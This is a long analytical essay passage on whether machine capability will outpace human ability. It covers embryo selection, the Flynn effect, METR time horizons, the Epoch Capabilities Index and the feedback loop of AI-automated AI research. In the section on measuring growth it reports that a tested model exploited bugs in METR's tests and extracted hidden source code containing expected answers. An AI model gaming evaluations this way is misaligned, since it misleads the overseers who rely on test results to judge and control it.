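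The decline in Iceland is roughly sixteen times as fast as the rise in the schooling score that Akbari and colleagues found over ten thousand years, though the two scores aren't identical. Short-term changes in the fossils were also much larger than the long-term trend. A decline like Iceland's would matter a great deal if it lasted for many centuries, but the direction of selection depends on customs about marriage, work and contraception, which rarely last that long.

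The Icelandic data also show a weakness of the breeder's equation. Men with more schooling had about as many children as other men, or slightly more, so the equation would predict no genetic decline through fathers. But men with higher education scores had fewer children, however much schooling they had received. The equation fails here because the genes affect family size in ways that don't go through schooling.

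*Human Capital Mediates Natural Selection in Contemporary Humans* (Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui, 2022) examined 33 polygenic scores in 409,629 Britons. People with scores that predict higher earnings, more education and better health tended to have fewer children, especially if their incomes were low. The pattern reversed among women who had their first child at 22 or later. The paper's economic explanation is that a higher wage makes children more affordable, but also means that parents give up more earnings when they spend time on them, and this loss affects poorer people and single parents most.

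Several of the British scores rose or fell by about 5% of a standard deviation over thirty years of births, or roughly one generation. Emigration and differences between people who volunteer for such studies and people who don't could each explain some of this. Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui think it is too early to tell whether selection today has any important effect on the population's average traits.

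*Natural selection on reproductive timing varies by education in twentieth-century Estonia* (Meitern and Hõrak, 2025) used records of schooling instead of genes. Women with only primary education had the most children throughout the period studied, but among men born since the 1950s, the better educated had more children. The Estonian register sometimes omits fathers, and it may omit poorly educated ones more often, so the figures may exaggerate the pattern among men.

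### Schooling and the Flynn effect

While Icelanders' genetic scores for education were falling, people in many countries were getting much better at IQ tests. James Flynn first documented this in the 1980s, and two large meta-analyses found gains of about three points per decade through the twentieth century. That is almost nine points per generation, about ten times the largest estimate of genetic decline in Iceland. The gain in a single year, 0.3 points, is about ten times what selection would add in a generation at the naive ancient-DNA rate.

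| Evidence | Period | What changed | Change per generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gingerich | 3.2 million years | Brain volume | +0.0001 SD |
| Akbari and colleagues | 10,000 years | Polygenic score for intelligence tests | +0.002 SD |
| Kong and colleagues | Births from 1910 to 1990 | Polygenic score for education | −0.03 SD |
| Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui | About 30 years of births | Several of 33 polygenic scores | About 0.05 SD, up or down |
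| Flynn effect | Twentieth century | IQ test scores | +0.6 SD |

SD stands for standard deviation. The rows measure different things. One SD of a polygenic score corresponds to far less than one SD of test performance, so the table understates how much larger the Flynn effect is than the effect of selection.

Genes can't have changed fast enough to cause the Flynn effect, so researchers look to better nutrition, medicine and schooling. They disagree about which abilities rose. In *To g or Not to g?*, Giangrande, Womack and colleagues (2026) studied 1,187 children tested in Louisville, Kentucky, between 1957 and 1999. Later-born children scored higher on the same test. Children also scored lower on new editions, because the publisher had reset the average to match a population that had improved.

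But the parts of the test that track general ability more closely did not tend to show larger gains. *Increasing IQ Test Scores and Decreasing g* reports a similar pattern in Austria, where scores rose between 2005 and 2018 but different abilities became less closely linked. People seem to have improved at many particular skills, but this may not amount to a general rise in intelligence.

The rise in intelligence test scores has also slowed or reversed in many places. According to *The secular trend of intelligence test scores*, one review found falling scores in seven European countries among people tested between 1975 and 2012. Some researchers suspected that scores were falling because less able people were having more children.

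*Flynn effect and its reversal are both environmentally caused* (2018) used Norway's army tests to compare the scores of brothers born in different years between 1962 and 1991. Brothers have the same parents, so if scores fell only because some families had more children than others, there would be no decline from older to younger brothers. But the differences between brothers reproduced the whole pattern of rise, turning point and decline. Bratsberg and Rogeberg, the economists who ran the study, conclude in *Norwegian IQ scores are falling but genes are not to blame* that any genetic effect over those years was negligible. They don't know which change in the environment was responsible.

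The tests themselves may partly explain the fall in scores. Norwegian conscripts' scores fell mainly in arithmetic and vocabulary, and *Cognitive Testing Practices for Basic Military Training in the Nordic Countries* cites research that attributes this to digital calculators and outdated words in the tests. Conscripts now score lower, but with a phone they can do far more arithmetic than their fathers could on paper.

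Schooling and health have raised human performance much faster than genes have, but they don't look able to keep pace with anything that doubles every few years. The Flynn effect is a linear gain of three IQ points per decade, and *Generational IQ test score changes and the positive manifold of intelligence* suggests that the benefits of better nutrition and medical care may have reached a ceiling.

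### Culture and tools

People who reject the Darwinian model have a stronger case if they count tools and accumulated knowledge as part of human ability, as Butler did in his reply to himself. Engineers today differ very little genetically from people who lived a thousand years ago, yet they can build aeroplanes because they have tools and knowledge that those people lacked. On this view, the relevant rate is how quickly a society learns, and genes have had little to do with it for a long time. The same applies to the decline in Iceland. Kari Stefansson, one of the researchers, said in a statement quoted by ZME Science that education levels had risen for decades anyway because people control the education system.

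World economic output gives some idea of how fast this cultural growth has been. In *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), Robin Hanson fitted exponential curves to estimates of output spanning two million years. In the hunting era, output doubled about every 224,000 years. After farming spread, it doubled about every 900 years. His curve for industry doubles every 6.3 years. The actual world economy has doubled more slowly, about every 15 years, because in his model the shift to industry was still incomplete.

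Each of these changes made growth more than a hundred times as fast, and the one from farming to industry happened too quickly for genes to explain it. The rate of human progress has changed abruptly at least twice, so progress isn't slow by nature. However, the early estimates are very rough, and output isn't the same as ability. Most of the growth in output during the farming era came from population growth, so an ordinary farmer in 1500 was not much more productive than one a thousand years earlier.

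Hanson's figures can also support the argument that machines could quickly overtake people. If another change of the same size came, output would double in weeks or even days, and he thought intelligent machines were the most likely cause. Even without such a change, a human doubling time of 15 years would delay the overtaking by only about six months in the earlier example, where a machine starts at 1% of the human level and doubles every year.

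A more ambitious version of the rival view avoids this problem by applying Butler's reply to AI, so that people and machines advance together. A person with an AI system can always match it by accepting its answers. But if the pair does no better than the system alone, people have kept up only by relying on the machine, without contributing anything themselves.

### People working with AI

Chess players tried partnerships with computers early. After his defeat by Deep Blue, Garry Kasparov promoted a form of chess in which people play with a computer's help. He later described a 2005 tournament in which two amateurs with three ordinary computers beat grandmasters who also had computers, because the amateurs were better at using theirs. For a time, a person and a computer together played better than either alone, but chess programs have since become so strong that a person can rarely improve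 on their moves.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments from several fields. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. Working together improved on both when people were better than the AI, but adding a person made the results worse when the AI was better. Teams of people and AI also did better at creating things, such as text, than at making decisions.

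Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 doctors difficult cases and let half the doctors use GPT-4. Those with GPT-4 scored 76%, and the others scored 74%. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it, so the doctors who had it often didn't use its better answers.

A person who can overrule a more accurate machine may make its results worse, and the risk grows as the machine improves. Suppose an AI is right in 90 cases out of 100 and a doctor in 75, and that their errors are independent. The doctor is right in 7.5 of the 10 cases the AI gets wrong, so a perfect judge of whom to trust could reach 97.5%. But the doctor is also wrong in 22.5 of the 90 cases the AI gets right. To do better than the AI alone, the doctor must be more than three times as likely to overrule it when the two disagree and the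 AI is wrong as when they disagree and the AI is right. If the AI improves to 99%, the doctor must be more than 33 times as likely.

The evidence against partnership has limits. Vaccaro and colleagues covered experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023, which used older AI systems, and the doctors had little practice with GPT-4. People may learn when to trust an AI. Most jobs also need several abilities, and as long as people are better at one of them, dividing the work can produce better results than people or machines alone. The claim that people and machines advance together is therefore right about work in which people still have something to add. But partnership doesn't stop machines from overtaking people at a task, because by then the person's help has become useless or harmful.

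### Changing genes on purpose

The Darwinian model also leaves out deliberate genetic change. Parents who use in vitro fertilisation (IVF) could test several embryos and choose the one with the highest polygenic score. The expected gain depends on how much the embryos differ and how well the score predicts ability.

The Icelandic figures allow a rough estimate of the IQ gain from choosing the highest-scoring of ten embryos. One standard deviation of the education score was associated with 3.8 IQ points, but the British data on school results suggest that only about two-thirds of such a link may come from the child's own genes, which leaves 2.5 points. Embryos from the same parents differ less than unrelated people do, with a spread in the score of about 0.71 standard deviations, and the best of ten is on average 1.54 of those smaller standard deviations above the average embryo. The expected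 gain is therefore 2.5 × 0.71 × 1.54, or about 2.7 points. Karavani, Zuk and colleagues (2019), in *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility*, estimated about 2.5 points with the technology of the time.

Better scores would help more than extra embryos. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom, in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014), estimated that if scores captured nearly all the relevant inherited differences, choosing the best of ten embryos could add about 11.5 points, and choosing the best of a hundred about 19. These effects are large for one child, but the population would change much less. If a tenth of parents used embryo selection and their children gained 2.7 points on average, the population average would rise by about 0.27 points per generation, almost the same as in the first example of the breeder's equation.

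Gene editing doesn't depend on which embryos the parents have, but each gene has very little effect. The strongest single variant in Iceland explained 0.10% of the variation in schooling. If half of all copies of that gene carry the helpful version, giving a child two helpful copies in place of two of the other version would add about 0.09 standard deviations, or roughly four months of school. A large gain would take hundreds of edits in one embryo. Editors would also need to know which variants cause the effect and which merely sit near the cause on the chromosome, and many variants affect more than one trait.

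Hawking pointed out that people have to wait for any gain, whatever its size, and his figure of 18 years was if anything too short. A child from an embryo chosen today will be about 25 before starting work as a researcher, which gives machines time for almost 17 of his 18-month doublings instead of 12.

Shulman and Bostrom described a way to avoid part of the delay. Scientists would grow eggs and sperm from the stem cells of selected embryos, combine them, and select again, completing several generations of selection in a laboratory within a few years. Nobody had done this in humans when they wrote. This method would make the gain much larger, but the resulting child would still take twenty-odd years to grow up.

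## What measurements of machine progress show

The argument also claims that machine capability grows exponentially. Moravec and Kurzweil plotted the speed and price of computers, but a faster computer isn't necessarily a more capable one. Two newer measures, METR's time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), track what AI models can do. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, measured by how long those tasks take skilled humans. Both measures have risen quickly, and both began rising faster around 2024.

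### How METR builds its time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR has over a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can check the answer to each. Skilled professionals attempt most of the tasks, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs an AI model six times on each task and fits a curve for the model's chance of success, *P*, on a task that takes a person *t* hours:

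*P* = 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^*s*)

Here *h* is the 50% time horizon, because *P* is one-half when *t* equals *h*. The exponent *s* measures how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer.

METR put the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5 at 2 hours 17 minutes. That figure is based on how long tasks take people, and models usually finish such tasks several times faster, so it doesn't mean that GPT-5 can work alone for two hours. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest, so it doesn't have an even chance at every task near its horizon.

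The horizon of any one model is quite uncertain. METR (2026) released a larger set of tasks and acknowledged that it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours and had estimated the rest. GPT-5's horizon rose to 3 hours 34 minutes on the larger set, although the model had not changed.

The growth rate is more reliable. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for errors in the human times. Such errors could move the horizons up or down by a factor of 2.3, but they changed the doubling time by less than 10%. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor shifts the line on a logarithmic chart up or down without changing its slope. If METR gave the hardest tasks to its best people, however, the times for those tasks would be too short, and the true growth would be faster than the chart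 shows. ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to check this.

### How Epoch AI builds its index

Most benchmarks are useful for only a short time. A test that is hard enough for the newest models would have given GPT-4 almost nothing, and a test that suited GPT-4 gives every new model nearly full marks. Epoch AI gets round this by linking tests through the models that have taken more than one of them. It gives each model a capability *C*, and each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a steepness *a*, and finds the values that best fit all the results at once:

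expected score = 1/(1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. The scale used for both capability and difficulty has an arbitrary zero and unit, which Epoch AI fixes by setting Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

The highest score on the index rose from 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 142.3 for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024, 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. A single score summarizes a model's ability fairly well because models that do better on one benchmark tend to do better on others. But the index doesn't measure abilities that no benchmark tests, so its rise doesn't refute Kelly's objection that intelligence is many abilities rather than one.

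### Whether growth has changed pace

METR's series covers three years from GPT-4 onwards before it runs into the limits of its tasks.

| Model | Months after GPT-4 | 50% time horizon | Doublings since GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0 | 3.5 minutes | 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 23 | 1 hour | 4.1 |
| GPT-5 | 29 | 3.6 hours | 5.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 32 | 5.3 hours | 6.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 35 | about 12 hours | 7.7 |
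| Claude Mythos Preview | 37 | at least 16 hours | at least 8.1 |

The first four horizons predate a correction by METR in March 2026. METR had made a mistake in regularisation, a mathematical penalty that keeps a fitted curve from taking extreme shapes. Fixing the mistake cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. If horizons double every three and a half months, a 20% cut equals about five weeks of progress, so the correction makes little difference overall.

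A bigger problem was that METR's tasks became too easy for the strongest models. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that the tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. If a model succeeds at nearly every task, there are too few failures to estimate its horizon well. Cheating has also become a problem. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model exploited bugs in the tests more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The model's estimated horizon depended heavily on how METR counted such runs.

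In September, METR (2026) instead used five difficult tasks to evaluate Claude Opus 5.5. In November, it published new results from much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes these tasks as "getting harder to measure". Some capabilities are still improving exponentially, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026).

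METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster from 2024. Later models made the speed-up much clearer. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about METR's larger task set, gives a doubling time of about three and a half months for models released from 2024 onwards, or roughly a tenfold increase each year.

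Epoch AI found a similar break in its index, estimating that the top score began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, at about 15 points a year. Both findings come from largely the same models, so they confirm each other less strongly than they seem to. The writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites a rule of thumb that five points on the index correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. By that rule, 15 points a year is three doublings, or one every four months, so the index and the time horizon are probably showing the same change.

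This knee is real in the sense that a change of slope on a logarithmic chart doesn't depend on the choice of axes. But if growth just switched from one steady rate to a faster one, it was exponential both before and after. Super-exponential growth requires doubling times that keep shrinking. Greenblatt's figures do shrink, but they come from few models, and METR ran out of tasks before anyone could tell whether the next doublings would be faster still. METR found that an exponential fitted its data much better than a straight line or a curve heading for infinity, but that comparison included only models released up to March 2025.

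The likely cause of the break is also a reason to doubt that the faster pace will last. Around 2024, AI companies began to spend much more on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful answers. *METR Time Horizons* argues that the faster pace will end once this training uses a sizeable share of the companies' total computing power. On that view, reinforcement learning is one of Kurzweil's S-curves, and growth will slow unless another method takes over.

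A model first learns to predict text, in a stage called pretraining, and its prediction errors are a separate measure of progress. In November 2026 OpenAI published these errors for its models. Zvi reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that they differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, but improved greatly between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2. If so, progress until late 2025 came almost entirely from later stages of training, and pretraining then began to contribute again. Ord suspects that this pattern is partly an artefact of measurement, and OpenAI admits that it had little text to test the models on.

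Anthropic's models may show a second acceleration. METR examined the company's internal data for eleven weeks for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reported that progress on Anthropic's own capability index since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR thinks AI's own contribution to research explains most of the increase, but warns that the index covers tasks that are easy to check. It also warns that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look more impressive by comparison. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

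The evidence for this break depends on models that the public can't use. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi accepts that the released models alone could be read as showing a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview and no change in the rate. A jump raises the trend line once without making it steeper, whereas a higher rate makes every later doubling faster. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, notes that METR's data include three internal models better than any released one, and Zvi thinks these rule out a single jump.

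Naam thinks much of the increase came from Anthropic catching up with its rivals, and OpenAI's figures show a much smaller change. According to a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), OpenAI's internal version of the ECI has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. That is about a sixth faster than Epoch AI's estimate of 14 points a year for the period since late 2024, so Anthropic's near-doubling doesn't yet hold for AI in general.

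### Chess ratings and the choice of unit

All of these growth rates depend on a choice of unit, which chess shows most clearly. Felten used chess ratings to argue that exponentially more computing brings only linear gains in ability. But a rating is a logarithm. If one player's rating is *d* points higher than another's, the odds of the stronger player winning (counting a draw as half a win) are:

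odds = 10^(*d*/400)

A lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one, and 800 points means a hundred to one. Every 120 points doubles the odds.

On Moravec's chart, the best chess program's rating rose linearly from 800 to 2,700 in 41 years, or about 46 points a year. Over the same period, the odds of beating a fixed opponent grew exponentially, doubling every 2.6 years for a 56,000-fold increase. Ord raises this point against papers that describe progress in chess as merely linear. He thinks it is unclear which description is better, because nobody has shown whether rating points or odds are the more natural unit.

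Felten's diminishing returns also look milder when progress is measured in odds. Over those 41 years, the number of move sequences that programs could examine doubled about 23 times and the odds doubled almost 16 times, so each doubling of the search raised the odds by about 60%. Felten's argument is about whether a more intelligent machine designs machines much faster, which neither ratings nor odds measure. The odds therefore don't refute his argument, but a straight line of chess ratings can't support it either, because the same progress is exponential when plotted as odds.

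Epoch AI's formula for the ECI has the same form as the one for chess ratings, so each additional point likewise multiplies a model's odds of success on a given benchmark by a fixed factor. The index therefore rises in a straight line if those odds grow exponentially. Progress doesn't have to be steady, though, and the break in 2024 shows that it wasn't. The scale has no meaningful zero, so percentage increases in the score are meaningless, and a gain of fifteen points a year on an index that stands at 167 doesn't show that growth is slow.

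This explains the contrast, noted on the Effective Altruism Forum, between a shallow line on the ECI and a steepening curve for the time horizon. If five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the time horizon, the two charts show much the same progress in different units. This relationship also weakens Thorstad's request for a measure that grows exponentially, because anyone can turn a straight line into an exponential curve by changing the unit.

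Some conclusions don't depend on the unit of measurement. If a machine passes the best human player, it does so on the same day whether we measure skill by ratings or odds. Ord also shows that taking logarithms can't create or remove a singularity, because a quantity and its logarithm reach infinity on the same date, if they reach it at all.

Some changes of unit can turn an infinite value into a finite one, and Ord's example is close to METR's measure. Suppose a system has the same chance, in every hour of work, of making a mistake that makes it fail the task. If that chance is 10%, its 50% time horizon is 6.6 hours. At 1% the horizon is 69 hours, and at 0.1% it is 693 hours. If the chance falls to zero, the horizon is infinite, but the success rate on one-hour tasks has only risen from 90% to 100%.

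A system's time horizon can jump to infinity just because the system becomes fully reliable at one kind of task. Ord points out that the system might still learn slowly, need far more examples than a person does, or lack creativity. Even at the tasks in the test, another system could be much better, solving harder problems with less computing.

### How long machines take to cross the human range

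How much warning people get before machines overtake them depends on how widely human intelligence varies. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander compared two views of this on his blog, Slate Star Codex. Yudkowsky thinks the human range is narrow. In his view, people notice the gap between an average person and Einstein because they spend their lives among people, but the gap between a mouse and a chimpanzee is vastly larger. If he is right, an AI that took ten years to get from mouse to chimpanzee might pass the average person one day and Einstein the next.

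Alexander found this convincing until he saw data collected by the researcher Katja Grace. Chess programs took about fifty years to get from beating the worst human players to beating the best. Go programs also improved gradually for a long time. In 1997, the best one beat an eleven-year-old only with a huge handicap in its favour. The sudden jump that seemed to fit Yudkowsky's view better came at the end of this long climb, when programs went from never having beaten a professional to beating the champion Lee Sedol 4–1 within about six months.

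Machines have crossed the range of human ability much faster in more recent cases. In the ImageNet contest, programs had to identify what was in a photograph. Two people took the same test. One got about 12% wrong, and the other, who had practised more, got about 5% wrong. The best programs passed the first person in 2013 and the second in 2015. On a collection of competition mathematics problems published in 2021, a computer science doctoral student scored about 40%, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad scored 90%. Machines passed the student in 2022 and the medallist in 2024.

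| Field | Lower human mark | Upper human mark | Time to cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | The worst players | World champion | About 50 years |
| Go | A child giving a large handicap | Champion | About 20 years |
| Image recognition | A less practised person | A well-practised person | About 2 years |
| Competition mathematics | A doctoral student in another field | Olympiad gold medallist | About 2 years |

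Part of the difference comes from which human levels were chosen for comparison. Going from 40% to 90% in mathematics multiplies the odds of solving a problem by 13.5, while the chess programs on Moravec's chart improved their odds of winning 56,000-fold. But the odds in mathematics also doubled about every seven months, over four times as fast as in chess. Although the odds of winning a game and of solving a problem are only roughly comparable, the shorter distance doesn't seem to explain the whole difference.

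On FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems, the best score rose from about 5% in July 2025 to 97.6% on a corrected version in September 2026. The problems are so specialised that most mathematicians would fail nearly all of them. Because the test starts close to the upper end of human ability, this rise isn't a crossing of the human range in the same sense.

Alexander considered several ways to reconcile Yudkowsky's argument with Grace's data. Grace's explanation is that harmful mutations make people's abilities vary. Breaking a random part can make a machine much worse, but that doesn't mean the machine was easy to build or would be easy to improve. Another possibility is that people play chess with brains that evolved for other purposes, so a beginner uses little of the brain's power on the game. Driving counts against this, because it relies on vision and movement, which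 brains did evolve for, yet when Alexander wrote, self-driving cars had been stuck for some time between the worst and the best human drivers.

He also suggested that a machine might be far ahead at some parts of a task and far behind at others, and so average out in the human range. But he came to take seriously the idea that the human range is enormous, perhaps as large as the gap between a mouse and an average person. If so, people would have more time while machines cross it. It would also mean that evolution increased intelligence enormously in a short period, which suggests that intelligence is easy to scale up once the basic design works.

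His readers offered a simpler explanation. People only hold contests between humans and machines where both have a chance, so they ignore the many tasks at which one side is hopeless. They are also most likely to find a machine within the human range on tasks where that range is wide, since machines take longer to cross it. If this is right, the human range in chess and Go is wider than usual. The faster crossings in image recognition and mathematics suggest that current methods can take machines across the human range on a particular task in a couple of years, which gives people much less time to adjust than they had with chess, though there is still no example of Yudkowsky's one-day crossing.

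### Evidence against a general crossing

Machines have passed the best people at many tests, but succeeding at long tasks only 50% of the time isn't enough for most jobs. GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success but only 25 minutes at 80% (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*). These two figures give an exponent *s* of about 0.8 in METR's curve. If the curve kept its shape, the horizon at 99% would be about half a minute. METR doesn't report 99% horizons because measuring them accurately would require many more tasks, and very short ones.

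The shorter horizons at higher reliability may only mean a delay. METR finds that the 50% and 80% horizons grow at similar rates and expects the same at higher levels of reliability. The 80% horizon is 5.5 times shorter than the 50% horizon, a gap of about two and a half doublings. At Greenblatt's 135 days per doubling, a model should reach GPT-5's 50% horizon with 80% reliability about eleven months after GPT-5.

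Naam argues that real work shows a much larger gap. He estimates that AI systems succeed 80% of the time on research tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for unclear instructions and faulty tools. A forecast based on benchmark scores gives task lengths 41 and 33 times as long for the same success rate. Exponential growth could make up a 33-fold gap in about five doublings, but only if performance at work improves as fast as performance on the tests. Naam says it doesn't, and that the gap at OpenAI widened between June and October 2026.

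His comparison has some weaknesses. The tasks differ, and METR measures a task by the time it takes a skilled person who is new to the project. Someone who knows the project well may need far less, as METR itself has warned. Results at work also look better at a lower level of reliability. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that by October its agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, twice the share in March.

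AI performance depends on the kind of task as well as its length. METR's original tasks are self-contained and have answers that a program can check. Most jobs involve working with other people and pursuing goals that are harder to score. METR found that AI systems did substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of running automatic tests. It expects time horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude.

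METR's November 2026 update included tasks that require judgment. In one, models designed new tests of AI. METR's researchers rated the designs and, according to Newsroom America, found none of them useful. In another, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people. These are only two tasks, but choosing what to test and recognising a good argument are a large part of research.

High scores on tests of general ability can be misleading. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games meant to measure how efficiently a system learns. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% and needed about half as many actions per level as people. The score was 62.7% when the model ran with neutral software instead of software OpenAI had designed for it. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, said that even a perfect score wouldn't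 prove general intelligence, because closed puzzles with fixed rules don't capture the open-ended complexity of the world.

This unevenness could plausibly persist because much of the recent progress has come from reinforcement learning, which works best where a program can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics. The method is harder to use where success is vague or takes years to become clear, as in choosing a research direction. Ord thinks that even with unlimited computing, systems trained by current methods might not do well at such work.

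## Whether AI research done by AI can sustain acceleration

People who expect an intelligence explosion and people who doubt it disagree most about what happens when AI systems help to improve AI. Either each improvement leads to a larger one, or the gains shrink until progress depends on people and chips again. Self-sustaining acceleration would continue without more staff or chips. The recent speed-up doesn't settle whether this is possible, because a company can accelerate its research for years by adding both.

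### The loop and its three links

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Tom Cunningham of METR and eight co-authors model a loop in which better algorithms make AI models more capable, these models add to the research effort, and the added effort produces better algorithms. The loop works even while people still do much of the research.

Each link has an elasticity, the percentage by which its output rises when its input rises by 1%. The capability elasticity measures how much capability rises when algorithms become 1% more efficient, meaning that they need 1% less computing to train a model of a given standard. The research elasticity measures how much research effort rises when models become 1% more capable. The return to research measures how much algorithms eventually improve when research effort rises by 1%, after allowing for ideas getting harder to find.

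The strength of the loop is the product of the three elasticities. Progress accelerates by itself only if that product is above 1. If it is 0.5, a 1% increase in research effort leads to a further 0.5%, then 0.25%, and the total never exceeds 2%. A loop with a strength below 1 still adds to progress, but progress fades if the supply of people and chips stops growing.

The return to research is the ratio *λ*/*β* from Jones's model. In the fully automated version of that model, the other two elasticities multiply to 1, so the strength of the feedback loop depends only on that ratio. While people still do much of the work, better models speed up only part of it, so the loop can be weak even if the ratio is high.

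### How strong the loop is now

Cunningham and colleagues put the return to research at roughly 1, because algorithmic efficiency, research staff and the computing used for experiments had each been roughly tripling every year. They measured capability as the exponential of a model's ECI score. Across models, each doubling of training computing has added about 4.5 ECI points, which makes the capability elasticity about 6.5.

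The product then reaches 1 if the research elasticity is 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that each additional ECI point raises research effort by about 15%, compounded continuously.

Nobody has measured the research elasticity properly. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, studies hadn't clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's engineers have since estimated in a survey that Claude makes them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is (ln 4)/16, or about 9% per point. Multiplying the unrounded figure by 6.5 gives a loop strength of about 0.56. The loop strength would reach 1 if Claude had made research about twelve times as productive over those 16 points.

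If the loop kept its strength of 0.56, each 1% of research effort from outside would eventually improve algorithms by 1/(1 − 0.56), or about 2.3%. METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic had become 1.9 times as fast is not evidence that the acceleration can sustain itself, because a loop of about 0.5 could eventually double the pace.

The result is very sensitive to the inputs. Estimates of how fast algorithms improve range from 2.5-fold a year, for the first stage of training at the largest scale, to tenfold a year for all stages. In METR's survey, technical workers reported productivity gains of 1.4 to 2 times, well below Anthropic's fourfold figure. Quadrupling staff productivity also doesn't quadruple research, because experiments need chips too. One estimate puts salaries at about a third of the cost of developing a model. If staff supply a third of the research effort, quadrupling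 their productivity raises the total only about 1.6-fold.

| Change to the calculation | Loop strength |
|---|---|
| None | 0.56 |
| Algorithms improve tenfold a year | 1.18 |
| Algorithms improve 2.5-fold a year | 0.47 |
| AI doubles productivity instead of quadrupling it | 0.28 |
| Staff supply a third of research effort | 0.19 |
| Algorithms improve tenfold a year and AI doubles productivity | 0.59 |

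Only one row exceeds 1, and it combines the fastest estimate of algorithmic progress with a productivity figure that Cunningham and colleagues consider very likely too high. It also assumes that research effort only tripled each year. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. Counting that coding as research effort would lower the return to research, but the companies don't publish what they spend on it. The loop is therefore probably still below 1, though the calculation doesn't establish how far below.

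Cunningham and colleagues think the loop is getting stronger. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, which barely affected their work. In an Anthropic comparison of research decisions, Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the company's 2025 models. An average over 16 points would not show a recent rise. Suppose AI doubled productivity over the first 12 points and doubled it again over the last four. The average gain would be 9% per point, but the recent gain would be 17%, which is above the threshold.

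### What AI companies report about their own research

Anthropic and OpenAI publish figures that bear on the research elasticity, but most measure how much work AI does, not how much faster research goes. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) report in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that AI wrote over 80% of Anthropic's approved code by May 2026, up from a few percent in January 2025. They also cite Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, which divides the company's research into 378 kinds of task and weights each by staff time. The weighted share of tasks that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

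Going from 1% to 26% in five months is extraordinary, but it may have sped up research only modestly so far. As in Thorstad's argument about bottlenecks, the work AI doesn't do limits the overall speed. If AI did 26% of the work instantly, research would be only 1.35 times as fast, whereas at 95% it would be 20 times as fast. Most of the speed-up comes from automating the last few tasks, which are probably the hardest.

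Other evidence suggests AI is still some way from doing those tasks. GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging problems that experienced people can solve in hours or days. The gap Naam found between benchmark forecasts and real research work at OpenAI also supports this.

METR has also tested whether spending more on AI agents that do research keeps producing results. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes the experiment, in which agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that many people had already worked on. Human contributors' time cost roughly $2,500 for each 1% of speed-up. The agents' first improvements cost much less, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars. This result comes from a single run on one problem and may not hold for newer models. If it does hold more generally, a million copies of such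 an agent would mostly find the same easy improvements.

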